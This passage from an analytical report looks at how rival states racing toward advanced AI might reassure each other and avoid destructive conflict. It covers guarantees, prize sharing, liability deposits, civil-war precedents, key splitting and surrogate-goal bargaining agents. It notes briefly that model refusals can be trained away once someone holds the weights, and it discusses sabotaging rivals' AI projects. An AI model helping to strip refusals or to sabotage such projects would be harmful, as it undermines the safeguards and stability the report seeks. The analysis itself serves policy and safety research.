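A may need to do less than these numbers suggest, because B may already doubt that A would harm it. If B thinks an unrestrained A would attack with probability 0.8, A only has to lower this to 0.6, so a guarantee that would prevent one in four such attacks is enough.

Protection works less well when B is spiteful, because B resents A's success itself. Suppose A's victory lowers B's satisfaction by 50 points even if A leaves B alone. Losing is then worth −50 with protection and −150 without, and the threshold rises from 0.4 to 0.9. If A's victory lowers B's satisfaction by 70 points, losing is worth −70 even with a perfect guarantee, so B prefers destruction. A share works better in this case, because each point A hands over benefits B and reduces the gain B resents. If A gave up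 10 of its 100 points, losing with full protection would be worth 10 − 63 = −53, and B would concede.

### Signals of restraint

In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest ask how the United States could convince rivals that it would not threaten their survival, even if AI made it easy to do so. They consider four kinds of costly signal, which differ in when the sender bears the cost and whether that cost depends on the sender's later behaviour.

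| Signal | When A pays | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Tied hands | Later, but only if it breaks its promise | A public vow that its leaders would be embarrassed to break |
| Sunk cost | Now, whatever it does later | The expense of mobilising troops in a crisis |
| Instalment cost | Later, whatever it does | The upkeep of a military base abroad |
| Reducible cost | Now, but it recovers the money by keeping its promise | A deposit held by a third party |

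A state can use sunk costs to show that it is serious about fighting, but not that it will hold back. Suppose state A would lose 30 points in a preventive war. If A is restrained and doesn't want to dominate state B, it would give up as much as 30 points to avoid the war. An aggressive A would also gain 100 points by dominating B later, so it would give up as much as 130. B learns nothing from any sacrifice a restrained A would make, because an aggressive A would make it too. Instalment costs fail for the same reason.

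Tied hands and reducible costs can work because they change what A will want to do later. If A would lose more than 100 points by breaking its promise, even an aggressive A will keep it, so B can rely on the promise without knowing which kind of A it faces. If the penalty is only 40, an aggressive A will make the promise, wait until it is strong enough and then break it.

Patell and Guest see two obstacles to all such signals. One is that A's power will change. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, and other countries might be unable to punish a state that had become more powerful than they were.

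The other obstacle is that A's intentions may change, because new leaders take office or because the old ones become more tempted to dominate once they can. In Patell and Guest's model, B holds off only if the chance of such a change is no greater than B's loss from war divided by its loss from domination. If those losses are 60 and 100, the limit is 0.6, which is 1 minus the 0.4 threshold. If each year brings a 5 percent chance that A will turn aggressive for good, the cumulative chance passes 60 percent in the eighteenth year. But a B that expects to catch up within ten years faces only about a 40 percent chance, so it can hold off.

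Patell and Guest recommend combining several weaker measures for the near future. The United States could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that define how its AI models should behave. It could appoint officials with records of restraint, and Congress could demand a say before any first strike. The wording of that demand would matter, because one earlier bill on war powers covered only combat operations that involved members of the armed forces and lasted more than a week, and an AI-assisted first strike might not meet either condition. New rules about AI-derived weapons could also backfire by convincing rivals that such weapons were coming.

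### Removing the option to dominate

A could instead make itself unable to dominate B. Patell and Guest call this a foreclosure guarantee. For example, A could build AI systems that lacked the abilities needed for domination, or that refused to help with it. If B were sure of this, it would no longer have reason to fear A's lead.

B would find it very hard to be sure. Developers cannot yet make models refuse reliably, and anyone who has a model's weights can cheaply train the refusals away. B would have to check the systems it knew about and confirm that A had no secret ones. AI limited to peaceful research could still make discoveries with military uses. It might also help build a successor without those limits. Developers could try to make each system pass its limits on to the next, but this would make it harder to correct a system whose goals turned out badly.

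Limits on weapons could be simpler. One option is an "active shield", a weapon that can fire only in response to an attack. A would have to convince B that A could not trigger its own shields by faking an attack, and that A had few ordinary weapons left. A weapon that disabled itself inside B's territory would be easier to trust, because it would only need to detect its own location.

In an escrow arrangement, A would hand valuable assets to a third party and get them back only by keeping its promise not to attack. A could still attack, but it would lose the assets. However, A could wait for the last repayment and then attack. Patell and Guest suggest that A could instead keep many of its AI chips in a country it does not control. A could use them remotely for as long as it liked, and the host country could seize or destroy them if A broke its promise.

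The deposit also has to stay large enough to matter. If it is worth 5 percent of A's economy and AI makes that economy ten times larger, its share falls to 0.5 percent. A could add to the deposit as its economy grows, or deposit things that AI cannot make more plentiful, such as historical treasures.

A might also take the deposit back by force. If domination is worth 100 points to A, a deposit of 100 is enough as long as A would certainly lose it by breaking its promise. If A has a 40 percent chance of recovering it, the deposit has to be about 167. The third party could reduce the chance of recovery by destroying the assets as soon as it saw an attack begin. But somebody else might destroy the deposited chips, as Iran's strikes on Amazon's data centres in the Gulf suggest, and A would then lose its reason to keep the promise.

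Patell and Guest think it very unlikely that the United States would accept such arrangements today. They propose them for a future in which preventive war is a much more serious danger.

### How large a share would calm the race

Under prize sharing, the loser of a race gets part of what the winner gains. Tan proposes it to close his "suicide region", where states race even though the winner expects to lose overall. He suggests a windfall clause, a treaty that would redistribute the profits of AGI.

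Let *S* be the follower's share, *I* what the leader spends to deploy, and *E* the expected loss from catastrophe for each state. The prize is *V*, and the system is safe with probability π. The payoffs are then:

- Leading: (1 − *S*)π*V* − *E* − *I*
- Following: *S*π*V* − *E*

As before, the expected loss from catastrophe cancels, so a state races once π*V* is above *I*/(1 − 2*S*). But the leader expects to gain overall only if π*V* is above (*I* + *E*)/(1 − *S*). The suicide region disappears when these two thresholds are equal:

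*I*(1 − *S*) = (*I* + *E*)(1 − 2*S*), so *S* = *E*/(*I* + 2*E*).

If *I* is 10 and *E* is 45, as in the earlier example, *S* is 45/100, or 0.45. Tan derives the same formula by looking for the share that makes states wait until deployment would benefit the two of them together, which requires π*V* to be at least *I* + 2*E*. Both methods agree because all three thresholds are equal at this share. If the system is safe with probability 0.5, each threshold is a prize of 200.

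| Follower's share | Smallest prize for which states race | Smallest prize for which the leader expects to gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 110 |
| 0.2 | 33 | 138 |
| 0.4 | 100 | 183 |
| 0.45 | 200 | 200 |
| 0.5 | No prize is large enough | 220 |

A modest share achieves little. At a share of 0.2, states still race at a loss for prizes between 33 and 138, a slightly wider range than with no sharing, because the leader keeps less of what it wins. The necessary share rises with the expected loss from catastrophe but never exceeds one half. At one half, each state would rather let the other pay for deployment, so both might delay a system worth having. Tan would still err toward a larger share, because the world can recover from a delay but not from a catastrophe.

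The share also gives the follower a reason not to sabotage the leader. Without a share, the follower in the earlier example gained by spending 10 points on sabotage that had an even chance of preventing deployment. With a prize of 200 and a share of 0.45, following is worth an expected share of 45 minus an expected loss of 45, or 0. Sabotage would halve both amounts and still use up 10 points, leaving the follower with −10.

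All this assumes that the winner hands over the loser's share. Suppose the states agree on equal shares, but each sees only a 0.8 probability that the winner will do so. The promised half is then worth 0.4 of the prize on average, and they race for any prize above 100. To close the suicide region, they would have to believe that the winner was at least 90 percent likely to hand over the share. Prize sharing therefore needs some of the guarantees described above.

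Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) also find, in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, that restraint is easier when the winner's advantage is smaller. In their model, each state either pauses, which is safe, or races, which carries a 15 percent risk of catastrophe. A safe win is worth 1 and a safe loss is worth 1 − *W*, where *W* is the winner's advantage. Suppose two equal rivals are both pausing, and one of them would be sure to win if it raced, unless catastrophe struck. If the winner takes everything (*W* = 1), that state will keep pausing only if it thinks a catastrophe would be at least 2.3 times as bad as winning is good. If *W* is 0.7, the threshold falls to 1.3 times. The size of the catastrophe matters here, unlike in Tan's simplest case, because pausing lowers the risk of one.

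### Making the leader liable

Tan's other remedy makes unsafe deployment more expensive for the leader alone. A regulator would require a large deposit before deployment, perhaps in escrow or through a catastrophe bond. The leader would lose the deposit if it deployed without an independent safety certificate, even if nothing went wrong. A fine imposed after an existential disaster would not deter the leader, because nobody would survive to collect it.

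In his equations, the leader loses the deposit whenever its system is unsafe. The deposit must then be twice each state's loss from a catastrophe, or 180 points in the example, to make the leader wait until deployment benefits both states. If the leader instead lost the deposit for every uncertified deployment, as his description suggests, 90 points would have the same effect.

Tan accepts that no company or government could deposit twice the value of a ruined world. He thinks the rule is more useful for severe but survivable accidents, and that smaller deposits would still help. With a deposit of 60, states would race only for prizes above 80, instead of 20. If the follower also got a 30 percent share, the threshold would rise to 200, the same as with a 45 percent share and no deposit.

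Liability works better for companies than for rival states, which have no regulator above them. A state might also be willing to lose the deposit if it could dominate everyone else. The deposit may slow A down, but it does not make losing more acceptable to B, because it does nothing for B if A wins.

### Guarantees in civil wars

Civil wars provide the best historical evidence about guarantees, because a settlement usually requires fighters to give up the weapons that protect them. In *The Critical Barrier to Civil War Settlement*, Walter (1997) studied 41 civil wars between 1940 and 1990, 17 of which reached formal talks. The talks led to a successful settlement in all six wars where outside powers guaranteed the terms, but in only two of the eleven without a guarantee. In those two, Colombia and Yemen, the rivals had no large partisan armies to disband.

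Walter argues that enemies often resolve the issues that divide them but are still afraid to disarm. Even a plan that was 95 percent safe might not satisfy them. The protection threshold formula shows how rejecting such a plan can be rational. If a group values annihilation at −1,000, further war at −40 and a secure peace at 0, it needs to be at least 96 percent sure of its safety before disarming.

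The settlement that ended white minority rule in Zimbabwe in 1979 gave both sides safeguards. The rebels gathered at camps far from the government's army bases, many of them near borders they could escape across. White settlers kept control of the air force, a fifth of the seats in the lower house of parliament and the right to British citizenship. Even so, the rebels signed only after Britain agreed to send 1,200 Commonwealth troops. Protection mattered more to their leader, Robert Mugabe, than a share of political power. He had said in 1977 that he would rather control the army and let his opponent hold every seat in parliament than the reverse.

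A generous share can make up for a weak guarantee to some extent. In 1972, Sudan's southern rebels had little more guarantee than the Ethiopian emperor's personal promise of safety, but they settled for a regional government and half the posts in the army's southern command. Lebanon's 1958 settlement had limited political terms, but 14,000 American troops backed it. Nigeria's Ibo rebels, by contrast, refused the government's offer of an amnesty, public jobs and largely Ibo police, with no outside guarantor.

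Six successes are not many, and outside powers may prefer to guarantee settlements that were likely to last anyway. *Liberal Social Reconstruction and the Resolution of Civil Wars in Central America* also questions whether guarantees have to involve force. Only 260 unarmed UN peacekeepers and 800 Venezuelan paratroopers backed Nicaragua's 1989 agreement. Later research on peacekeeping is more encouraging. The political scientist Page Fortna, interviewed by Legatis (2011) in *Q&A*, found that peacekeeping halves the risk of a return to war, partly by easing each side's fears about the other. Walter, Howard and Fortna (2020), in *The Extraordinary Relationship between Peacekeeping and Peace*, reviewed many studies and found a strong link between peacekeepers and peace, but also describe limitations of the quantitative research.

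Walter adds that no outside guarantee can end a war that the fighters prefer to any possible settlement. This suggests that guarantees may reassure actors who fear what happens if they lose, but not those who act out of spite.

She also says a credible guarantor needs its own reasons to keep the promise, enough force to punish whichever side breaks the agreement, and a visible sign of resolve, such as troops already in place. For AI, enough force is the hardest of these to secure, because no outside power could punish a state with a decisive strategic advantage. Other countries would have to act before A gained that advantage, or hold something A could not easily replace. The problem is easier for companies, because a court can protect a minority shareholder even from a dominant firm.

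### Exile and amnesty

Protecting B's country may not satisfy a leader who expects to go to prison. The leader described earlier valued prison at −100, safe exile at −30 and destruction at −50. He will choose exile over destruction only if he thinks it is at least 71 percent likely to stay safe. His opponents could offer him an amnesty at home, but they could withdraw it once they were in power. Exile would put him beyond their reach, but he would have to trust his host.

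Even brutal rulers once accepted exile. Ferdinand Marcos of the Philippines retired to Hawaii, and Idi Amin of Uganda to Saudi Arabia. But in 1998 Britain arrested Augusto Pinochet, the former ruler of Chile. It was the first time a country had arrested another country's former leader for international human rights crimes. In *Should I Stay or Should I Go?*, Krcmaric (2018) found that leaders who had presided over atrocities used to go into exile at almost exactly the same rate as other leaders, but are now about six times less likely to do so.

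A foreign government's promise not to prosecute a leader who gives up power is hard to rely on, because that government or another court may later decide to prosecute. *The Price of Justice* (Krcmaric 2014) describes how Charles Taylor gave up the presidency of Liberia in 2003 in return for refuge in Nigeria, whose president said he would not hand Taylor to an international court. After pressure from the United States and others, Nigeria gave him up in 2006, and he received a fifty-year sentence. In 2011 several countries offered sanctuary to Muammar Gaddafi of Libya, but he fought to the death.

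International prosecution also has an important benefit. In *The Justice Dilemma*, Krcmaric (2015) found that civil conflicts since 1998 have lasted longer when leaders responsible for atrocities were in power, but that leaders have also become about five times less likely to commit mass atrocities. He explains in OpenGlobalRights' *Leaders, exile, and the dilemmas of international justice* that a leader who wants to keep exile available has a reason to avoid atrocities, while one who has already lost that option has a reason to keep fighting. The atrocity figure is weaker evidence than the exile figure because it compares two periods that differed in many other ways, while the exile figure also compares leaders with one another.

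Rebel leaders face similar limits. *The Narrowing Path* (Kim, 2024) found that those implicated in serious abuses are more likely to seek exile when international courts have more influence over their home government, but have fewer places to go. *I'll Be Back?* (Krcmaric and Escribà-Folch, 2023) argues that exiled rulers can later destabilise the countries they left.

Governments could offer leaders a similar conditional exit in a conflict over AI. A leader who lost the race could count on safe exile unless he had ordered attacks on a rival's data centres. This would give him a reason not to attack, but once he had ordered an attack, he would have less reason to stop.

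### Whether sharing rewards threats

Sharing could encourage the behaviour it is meant to prevent. If A gives 20 points to any rival that threatens to destroy the prize, every rival has a reason to make the threat, as with the bluffers described earlier.

A can avoid this by promising the same share to every loser in advance. A rival that will get 20 points anyway gains nothing by threatening to destroy the prize to get them. It is easier to promise everyone protection than money. Giving 20 points to each of five rivals would use up a prize of 100, but A gives up about as much by accepting a binding limit on attacking other countries whether it has five rivals or one.

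The promise also has to come early, before one state becomes the likely winner. If two states are equally likely to win, each expects half the prize on average, whether or not they promise the loser 45 percent. If one state has an 80 percent chance of winning, it expects 80 percent of the prize without sharing and only 53 percent with it. It will agree only if it values a safer race at more than 27 percent of the prize.

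A may make even an early promise partly because B can do damage. One test is whether A would make the same promise to a rival that could not destroy anything. Tan's share passes because it slows the race even if the follower cannot do any damage, but a share that A offers purely to prevent sabotage fails.

Patell and Guest argue that restraint would benefit the United States, since a war with a near-equal would be very damaging even if it won. This is their reply to a similar complaint, that reassuring adversaries concedes too much. During the Cold War, the United States sometimes designed its nuclear forces for stability instead of victory. But Patell and Guest also worry that if a state can bind itself, adversaries could pressure it into unreasonable commitments. They therefore want researchers to focus on methods suited to reasonable demands, such as respect for sovereignty.

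B could also accept its 45 points and then threaten to destroy the prize unless it got more. An earlier agreement would help A, because Yudkowsky's rule for resisting unfair demands needs a standard of fairness, and the agreed share would provide one. A could refuse larger demands often enough to make them unprofitable, and withhold the share from any rival that attacked. But these measures would not stop a spiteful B that would accept no less than 50 points, even if A had promised it 45 early on.

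## Making destruction harder and threats less rewarding

No share or guarantee will satisfy every B, and A may not want to reward some of the parties that threaten it. A can instead limit what B is able to destroy or reduce what B gains by threatening to destroy it. The two sides can also agree on ways to slow a crisis.

### Limiting the means

Backups and spare sites reduce *d*, the fraction of the prize that an attack destroys, and so reduce what B can demand. In the earlier sabotage example, A could get 60 points without a deal, B could give up 10 points to cut that to zero, and Nash's rule gave B 45 points out of 100. Suppose A spreads its project over five equal sites and B can hit only two of them. Sabotage would then leave A with 36 points, so B's share would fall to (100 − 10 − 36)/2 = 27, compared with 20 if B could make no threat.

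In his chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Karl Mueller describes three ways to avert attacks on AI projects. "Protect and preempt" means hiding, hardening, defending or duplicating the targets, or striking the attacker's weapons first, though a first strike could start the war it was meant to prevent. "Threaten and respond" means promising to punish an attack. The threat is believable against a missile barrage but much less so against a small attack that nobody can trace. "Reassure and reward" means making peace more attractive to the rival.

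A has to pay for protection in advance, even if no attack ever comes. B can also look for whatever A has left exposed, so strong walls around a data centre achieve little if B can cut its power lines or bribe an engineer. And protection does little against attacks that B loses little by trying. If success would be worth 50 points to B and attempting a cyberattack would lose it 1 point, B will try whenever its chance of success is above 2 percent, whereas a missile strike that would bring 20 points of retaliation needs a 40 percent chance.

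The Gulf attacks are the best evidence that duplication works, since most of Amazon's customers recovered from copies elsewhere while the damaged sites stayed offline for months. Mueller thinks the size and variety of the American AI industry already make it hard to cripple. But he expects private companies to resist spending more on resilience unless someone convinces them of the danger.

Frelinger and Mueller (2026) build a national strategy on this idea in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*. They want the United States to make its AI industry more resilient and to keep developing ways to counter rivals' AI-enabled weapons as those weapons change. The strategy aims to avoid disaster whoever is ahead in the race, rather than to win the race or slow it. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, combines similar protections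 with formal American and Chinese promises not to attack each other's AI projects. He offers this as an alternative to MAIM, the sabotage-based deterrence that Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) proposed. He argues that nuclear deterrence kept the peace because neither side could get away with striking first, whereas MAIM relies on both sides being ready to strike first.

But hardening has a serious drawback. In the example, dispersal moves 18 points from B to A, and an A that no longer fears sabotage has less reason to slow down or offer B anything. If the power to damage A's project is B's only protection against domination, B may attack before the new sites open. Mueller recognises that a state cannot both protect its projects as much as possible and leave them vulnerable to reassure a rival. Mazarr worries less about this because he expects superintelligence to arrive gradually and unevenly,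 with no single moment at which A becomes unstoppable. If he is wrong, B has good reason to fear a well-protected A.

Protecting the side that is behind is safer than protecting the leader alone. The frightened B described earlier would give up destruction if its chance of elimination fell below 20 percent, and its own defences could lower the chance that far without B having to trust A's promises. Most measures that protect data centres also give their owner little new power to attack, as Mueller points out, though new weapons for countering a rival's weapons may look more threatening.

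### Shared custody and second signatures

A and B could also divide control of something so that neither can use or destroy it alone. In 1979 the cryptographer Adi Shamir showed how to split a secret key into pieces and choose how many are needed to rebuild it. Suppose A and B encrypt a model's weights and give one piece of the key to each of five people. If any three pieces unlock the model, any three people can take control of it, or destroy access to it by deleting their pieces. If all five pieces are needed, nobody can take control without the other four, but any one person can permanently lock everyone out.

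If five holders each have one piece of the key to an encrypted model and an independent 5 percent chance of turning destructive, the chance of losing the model is about 23 percent when unlocking it takes all five pieces and about 0.1 percent when it takes three. Requiring all five is riskier because any one holder can make the model unusable by destroying a piece. A better arrangement might give two pieces each to A and B and one to a neutral party, with any three unlocking the model. This arrangement would fail if somebody kept an unencrypted copy, which whoever runs the model has a chance to make.

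Rules that require a second person's approval work similarly. Two officers in an American missile launch centre have to turn their keys together. If each would wrongly launch one time in a thousand, requiring both reduces the risk to one in a million, as long as their mistakes are independent. Their mistakes are not independent when both officers obey the same order, and an American president can give that order without anyone's agreement.

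Such a rule would have formalised what Speer had to improvise in 1945. But if B wants its threat to frighten A, it has a reason to avoid anything that makes the threat less certain to be carried out. B should be more willing to accept safeguards against accidents and rogue officers, because it gains nothing from destruction it didn't choose.

### Slowing the crisis

Time and information can prevent destruction that neither side wants. Each of the usual arrangements addresses a different failure.

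| Arrangement | What it helps with | Main cost or weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Hotline | Misperception, such as taking an accident for an attack | Either side can lie |
| Agreed pause | Haste | The leader loses time, or uses it to get out of reach |
| Inspection | Private information about what a project can do | Exposes military and commercial secrets |
| Notice of major training runs | Misperception, and some private information | Tells a saboteur when to strike |

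During the Cuban missile crisis, formal messages between Kennedy and Khrushchev took hours to arrive, and Khrushchev announced his withdrawal over the radio to save time. The two governments set up a direct line the following year. A similar line between A and B could help if one of A's training runs failed and A suspected sabotage. But B would deny sabotage whether or not it was guilty, so A also needs a way to check. Mueller thinks better methods of tracing attacks are desirable whatever else a government does.

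Advance notice has a mixed record. In 1988 Washington and Moscow agreed to give each other at least 24 hours' warning of long-range ballistic missile launches. In 1995 Norway told Russia about a scientific rocket, but the notice never reached the Russian radar crews, and their alarm reached President Boris Yeltsin and his nuclear briefcase. Notice of a training run would have to reach the people who might mistake it for something else. Even then, they would learn the size of the run but not what the resulting model could do.

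A pause helps only if it stops the right activity. Suppose A's project will be out of B's reach in 30 days. If the two agree to 60 days without attacks while A keeps building, B gives up its only chance to stop the project. If A stops building too, it loses 60 days of its lead, perhaps to a third country that never joined the agreement.

Inspection could help the most but is the hardest to arrange. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in another chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues, place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control. Nuclear inspectors can visit a power plant without learning much about a country's conventional forces. AI inspectors might need to see algorithms, training data and how the owner uses its systems, which serve both civilian and military purposes. Vaynman and Volpe suggest that leading states and companies form a cartel that makes military AI easy to recognise,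 for example by requiring distinct hardware. Companies would join to gain government contracts and avoid exclusion from valuable markets. This might calm an arms race in drones, but it would do much less about a research system that looks civilian and could still give its owner a decisive advantage.

*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) begins with a one-off game between the United States and China in which cooperation produces the most growth but both sides choose sabotage. Communication would not help, because each side gains by sabotaging the other even if it is certain the other will hold back. If they play repeatedly, inspection can help, because each side can make its restraint depend on what it sees the other doing.

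These measures don't change a settled preference for destruction. If B values total loss at −50 and destruction at −20, a phone call, a pause and a thorough inspection won't change those values. The inspection might even confirm B's fears. A pause could still save the prize by giving A time to discover that B would accept 30 points, but the offer of those points, rather than the pause itself, would dissuade B from destroying it.

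### Refusing to pay

A can try to discourage threats by refusing all concessions. The best-known policy of this kind dates from 1973, when Palestinian gunmen took diplomats hostage in Sudan. President Richard Nixon said, in answer to a question, that the United States would not give in to blackmail. According to RAND's *Why the U.S. Swaps Prisoners but Doesn't Pay Ransom* (2014), the gunmen heard this on the news and killed two Americans and a Belgian hours later. Nixon's answer then became general policy.

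If a group loses 5 points by carrying out a kidnapping and gains 20 from a ransom, kidnapping is worthwhile only when the chance of payment is above 25 percent. But if the publicity alone is worth 6 points, the group will kidnap people even if nobody ever pays. RAND describes a study from the 1970s which found that kidnappers gained publicity and threw governments into crisis even when their demands failed. The study also found little correlation between a government's negotiating policy and later kidnappings.

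More recent figures suggest that refusing to pay ransoms leads to more hostage deaths. New America's *American Hostages More Likely to Remain in Captivity or Die* reports that jihadist groups freed eight in ten hostages from European Union countries, compared with one in three Britons and one in four Americans. New America's *To Pay Ransom or Not to Pay Ransom?* counted 90 Western hostages murdered since 2001. Of these, 41 were American, though only about one in five Western hostages was American. New America acknowledges that the prominence of the United States probably explains part of the difference. It found no clear evidence that kidnappers target Americans less often because of the no-ransom policy.

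The evidence that refusing concessions deters kidnappers is thinner. Council on Foreign Relations' *US Government Will Not Pay Ransom* cites evidence that kidnappers are less interested in Americans than in Europeans, but calls most of it anecdotal. Noronha (2024), in *Rethinking U.S. Hostage Policy in Gaza and Beyond*, reports that incidents involving Americans rose 175 percent over a decade and blames American concessions for worsening the problem. That is possible, but a rise in one country's total doesn't show what would have happened under a firmer policy. Brian Jenkins, a terrorism expert at RAND, told The Times of Israel that the evidence for deterrence was "meager and unconvincing".

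Refusing to give in to threats might deter them better in a contest over AI than it does in kidnappings. Kidnappers may seize whoever is within reach, while a government that threatens a rival's data centres has chosen its target and can study how that target responds. But if A refuses and B carries out its threat, A loses far more than a hostage-taker could destroy.

### Giving threats a harmless target

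A surrogate goal makes an executed threat less harmful without requiring A to refuse anything. In *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*, Baumann imagines someone who might receive death threats and so makes herself care intensely about something meaningless, such as preventing the creation of a platinum sphere exactly 42.82 centimetres wide. An extortionist can now threaten to make the sphere. She may still pay him, but if she refuses and he carries out the threat, he makes the sphere instead of killing her.

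People can hardly change their goals like this, but developers might be able to do it for an AI agent that bargains on their behalf. In the sabotage example, sabotage costs B 10 points. Suppose A's agent learns to treat B burning 10 points of its own money as if it were sabotage. Under the random refusal policy described earlier, A accepts B's demand for 45 points 54 percent of the time.

| | A's average | B's average |
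|---|---|---|
| B threatens sabotage | 30 | 20 |
| B threatens to burn its own money | 57 | 20 |

A does much better because it keeps its 60 points whenever it refuses. B does equally well either way, so the agent may have to give in slightly more often to the harmless threat for B to prefer making it.

A's owner will be tempted to cheat. Once refusal is harmless, an agent that always refused would earn A 60 points. But if B expected that, it would go back to threatening real sabotage. The agent therefore has to respond to the harmless threat just as it would to the original, and B has to be able to verify this. Baumann adds that the surrogate goal should rarely matter in ordinary life and should stay about as easy to threaten as the real one, even if circumstances change. B should also not be able to threaten both goals at once. Baumann's *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals* points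 out that the two sides often won't know exactly how attractive each threat is.

Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, tested four ways of building such an agent. They wrote 101 scenarios, each with an ordinary threat and an equally costly threat to burn money, and checked whether a model gave in equally often to both. Simply explaining the idea in the prompt worked worst. Fine-tuning, which they tested on the old model GPT-3.5, worked much better. So did using three separate prompts to detect a money-burning threat, translate it into the ordinary threat, and respond to the translation. The third prompt contains only the translated threat, which keeps the model from resisting more because the real threat was harmless. This method also had the fewest side effects on other tasks. The results show that the behaviour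 is feasible, but a rival would still have to believe that A was really using such an agent.

Surrogate goals suit a B that makes threats only to extract concessions. They are of little use against the parties this report is mainly about. A frightened B wants A's project gone because that makes B safer, and a spiteful B wants A to suffer. Neither gets what it wants by burning its own money.

### Keeping the bargain but removing the war

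Surrogate goals are one kind of safe Pareto improvement, a change to how parties bargain that leaves each at least as well off, whatever would otherwise have happened. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) gives the example of two countries that both want an oil-rich desert and leave the decision to expert representatives. Each representative can demand the desert or yield it, and can raise an army or not. Raising an army is always better for a country, since an armed country can invade an unarmed one. So both arm, and if both also demand the desert, they fight.

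The countries can instead tell their representatives not to send armies but to treat conflicting demands as if they still meant war, perhaps by paying them according to the scores in the middle column.

| What the representatives do | Score with armies (A, B) | Score they are told to use without armies | What the countries really get |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both demand | −3, −3 | −3, −3 | 1, 1 |
| A demands, B yields | 2, 0 | 2, 0 | 2, 0 |
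| A yields, B demands | 0, 2 | 0, 2 | 0, 2 |
| Both yield | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

The representatives face the same problem as before and should solve it the same way, so neither country loses bargaining power. If each demands the desert a quarter of the time, as in the game's symmetric equilibrium, war would have broken out one time in 16. Removing war raises each country's average payoff from 0.75 to 1. The countries don't need to know these odds, because neither is worse off in any row.

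This works only if the representatives ignore options that are always worse and treat two games with the same structure alike. Each country's instruction must also depend on the other's, because a country that disarmed alone would get −5 while its armed neighbour got 5.

*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) examines whether self-interested parties would agree to switch to a better outcome when their demands clash. In its model, the parties act through computer programs that can read one another's code. A program can make its usual demand, check whether it clashes with the other's, and if so switch to an outcome that is better for both and that both programs accept. In an example from a Center on Long-Term Risk research agenda, A demands half the influence over a successor AI system's values, while B demands 80 percent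 and will trigger a doomsday device if A refuses. If both programs can renegotiate, they keep these demands but agree that failure to reach a deal will lead to an ordinary struggle for control, without the device.

DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that each side prefers a program that can renegotiate, provided it believes the other side will not punish it for being willing to renegotiate. Under similar assumptions, each side can guarantee itself at least the worst payoff it would get in any efficient outcome, meaning one where neither side can do better without the other doing worse. This floor is useful to most bargainers, but not to a B that values total loss at −50 and destruction at −20. Giving A everything is efficient, so B's floor is −50, which is worse than destruction. A's floor is zero, the same payoff it would get if the prize were destroyed. Both could still switch to a split that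 gave B 30 points or more, but the theorem does not guarantee that they will.

The Center on Long-Term Risk also warns that making failed bargaining less destructive could lead B to demand more. If failure means a struggle worth 40 points to B instead of a doomsday worth nothing, B risks less by demanding 80 and may do so when it would otherwise have settled for 50. A should therefore agree to the change only if B's demands do not rise as a result. The Center adds that the two sides might insist on different improvements. Early AI systems or their developers might also rule out the whole approach by making crude commitments first, so the Center wants to test whether current models recommend such commitments.

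Requiring programs that can read each other's code is demanding. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025), in *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, look for improvements that rely only on promises whose breach others can detect afterwards. In their example, two countries dispute a newly ice-free seaway, and by default each gets −10 if both send their navies. They agree instead to write their choices on paper and let the result decide what they do. Whatever they write, each country ends up at least as well off as if both had made the same choices for real. If both write that they will send their navies, they draw lots, with a three in eight chance of sharing the disputed water, worth 2 to each, and a five in eight chance of fighting. This gives each an average of −5.5 instead of −10. If the lot falls on fighting, both would rather not, so something has to hold them to the agreement, and Sauerberg and Oesterheld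 suggest that reputation or a court could do this.

### How Delaware limits scorched earth

Company takeovers show what a court can do. A is a hostile bidder and B is the target company's board. Boards have responded with "scorched earth" defences, such as selling the best divisions or taking on huge debts, so that the bidder wins a company no longer worth having.

A poison pill is milder. It lets every other shareholder buy new shares at a discount if a bidder buys more than a set fraction of the company. Suppose a company has 100 shares worth $10 each and the bidder holds 20. If the others buy 80 new shares at $5, the company is worth $1,400 and each share about $7.78. The bidder's stake falls from $200 to about $156, and the other shareholders gain the $44 the bidder loses. A board's threat to use the pill is credible because the pill transfers value instead of destroying it.

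Delaware, the legal home of most large American companies, allows takeover defences but limits them. In *Unocal v. Mesa Petroleum* (1985), Mesa offered cash for just enough shares to gain control, and planned to pay the remaining shareholders in risky debt. Unocal's board responded that if Mesa succeeded, the company would borrow billions to buy out everyone except Mesa at a higher price. The Delaware Supreme Court allowed this because Mesa's offer pressured shareholders to sell quickly. But it held that directors must have reasonable grounds to see a threat and must respond in proportion to it.

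*Revlon v. MacAndrews & Forbes* (1986) went further. Revlon's board had agreed to sell the company to a friendly buyer, Forstmann Little. It also gave Forstmann an option to buy two divisions for at least $100 million less than Revlon's own bankers thought they were worth. Forstmann could use the option if a rival bidder acquired 40 percent of Revlon's shares. The court blocked the option. It held that once a sale was inevitable, the directors' job was to get the best price for shareholders, and no longer to protect the company from unwanted buyers.

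Delaware also restricts commitment devices. In 1998 its Supreme Court struck down a pill that barred a newly elected board from removing it for six months if the purpose was to sell to the bidder. Directors may resist a bid, but they may not bind their successors in this way. The drawback of the system is that managers can use permitted defences to protect their own jobs. In 2011 a Delaware court let the gas supplier Airgas keep its pill against a bidder that had pursued it for more than a year.

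### Without a court

Delaware's judges can establish the facts, decide whether a defence is proportionate, and stop it before it does any damage. Rival states have no shared court that can do all three. Inspectors could establish some of the facts, and a treaty could say in advance which responses are proportionate, but stopping a state in time is much harder.

Reputational damage and trade sanctions can discourage a state from breaking a promise it will have to make again, but they come too late to save a data centre that has already been destroyed. Exclusion from Vaynman and Volpe's cartel has the same limit. If B would lose 30 points by being excluded, the threat of exclusion deters it from cheating to gain 20, but not if it expects to lose everything anyway.

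National courts are a poor substitute, because each side can turn to its own, as in the Nexperia dispute.

States therefore have to put more protections in place beforehand. Splitting keys, storing copies in several countries and placing assets with a third party can all prevent or limit destruction without a court order. These measures work only while the holders remain independent, and a state that can seize the third party's territory can also take any keys held there.
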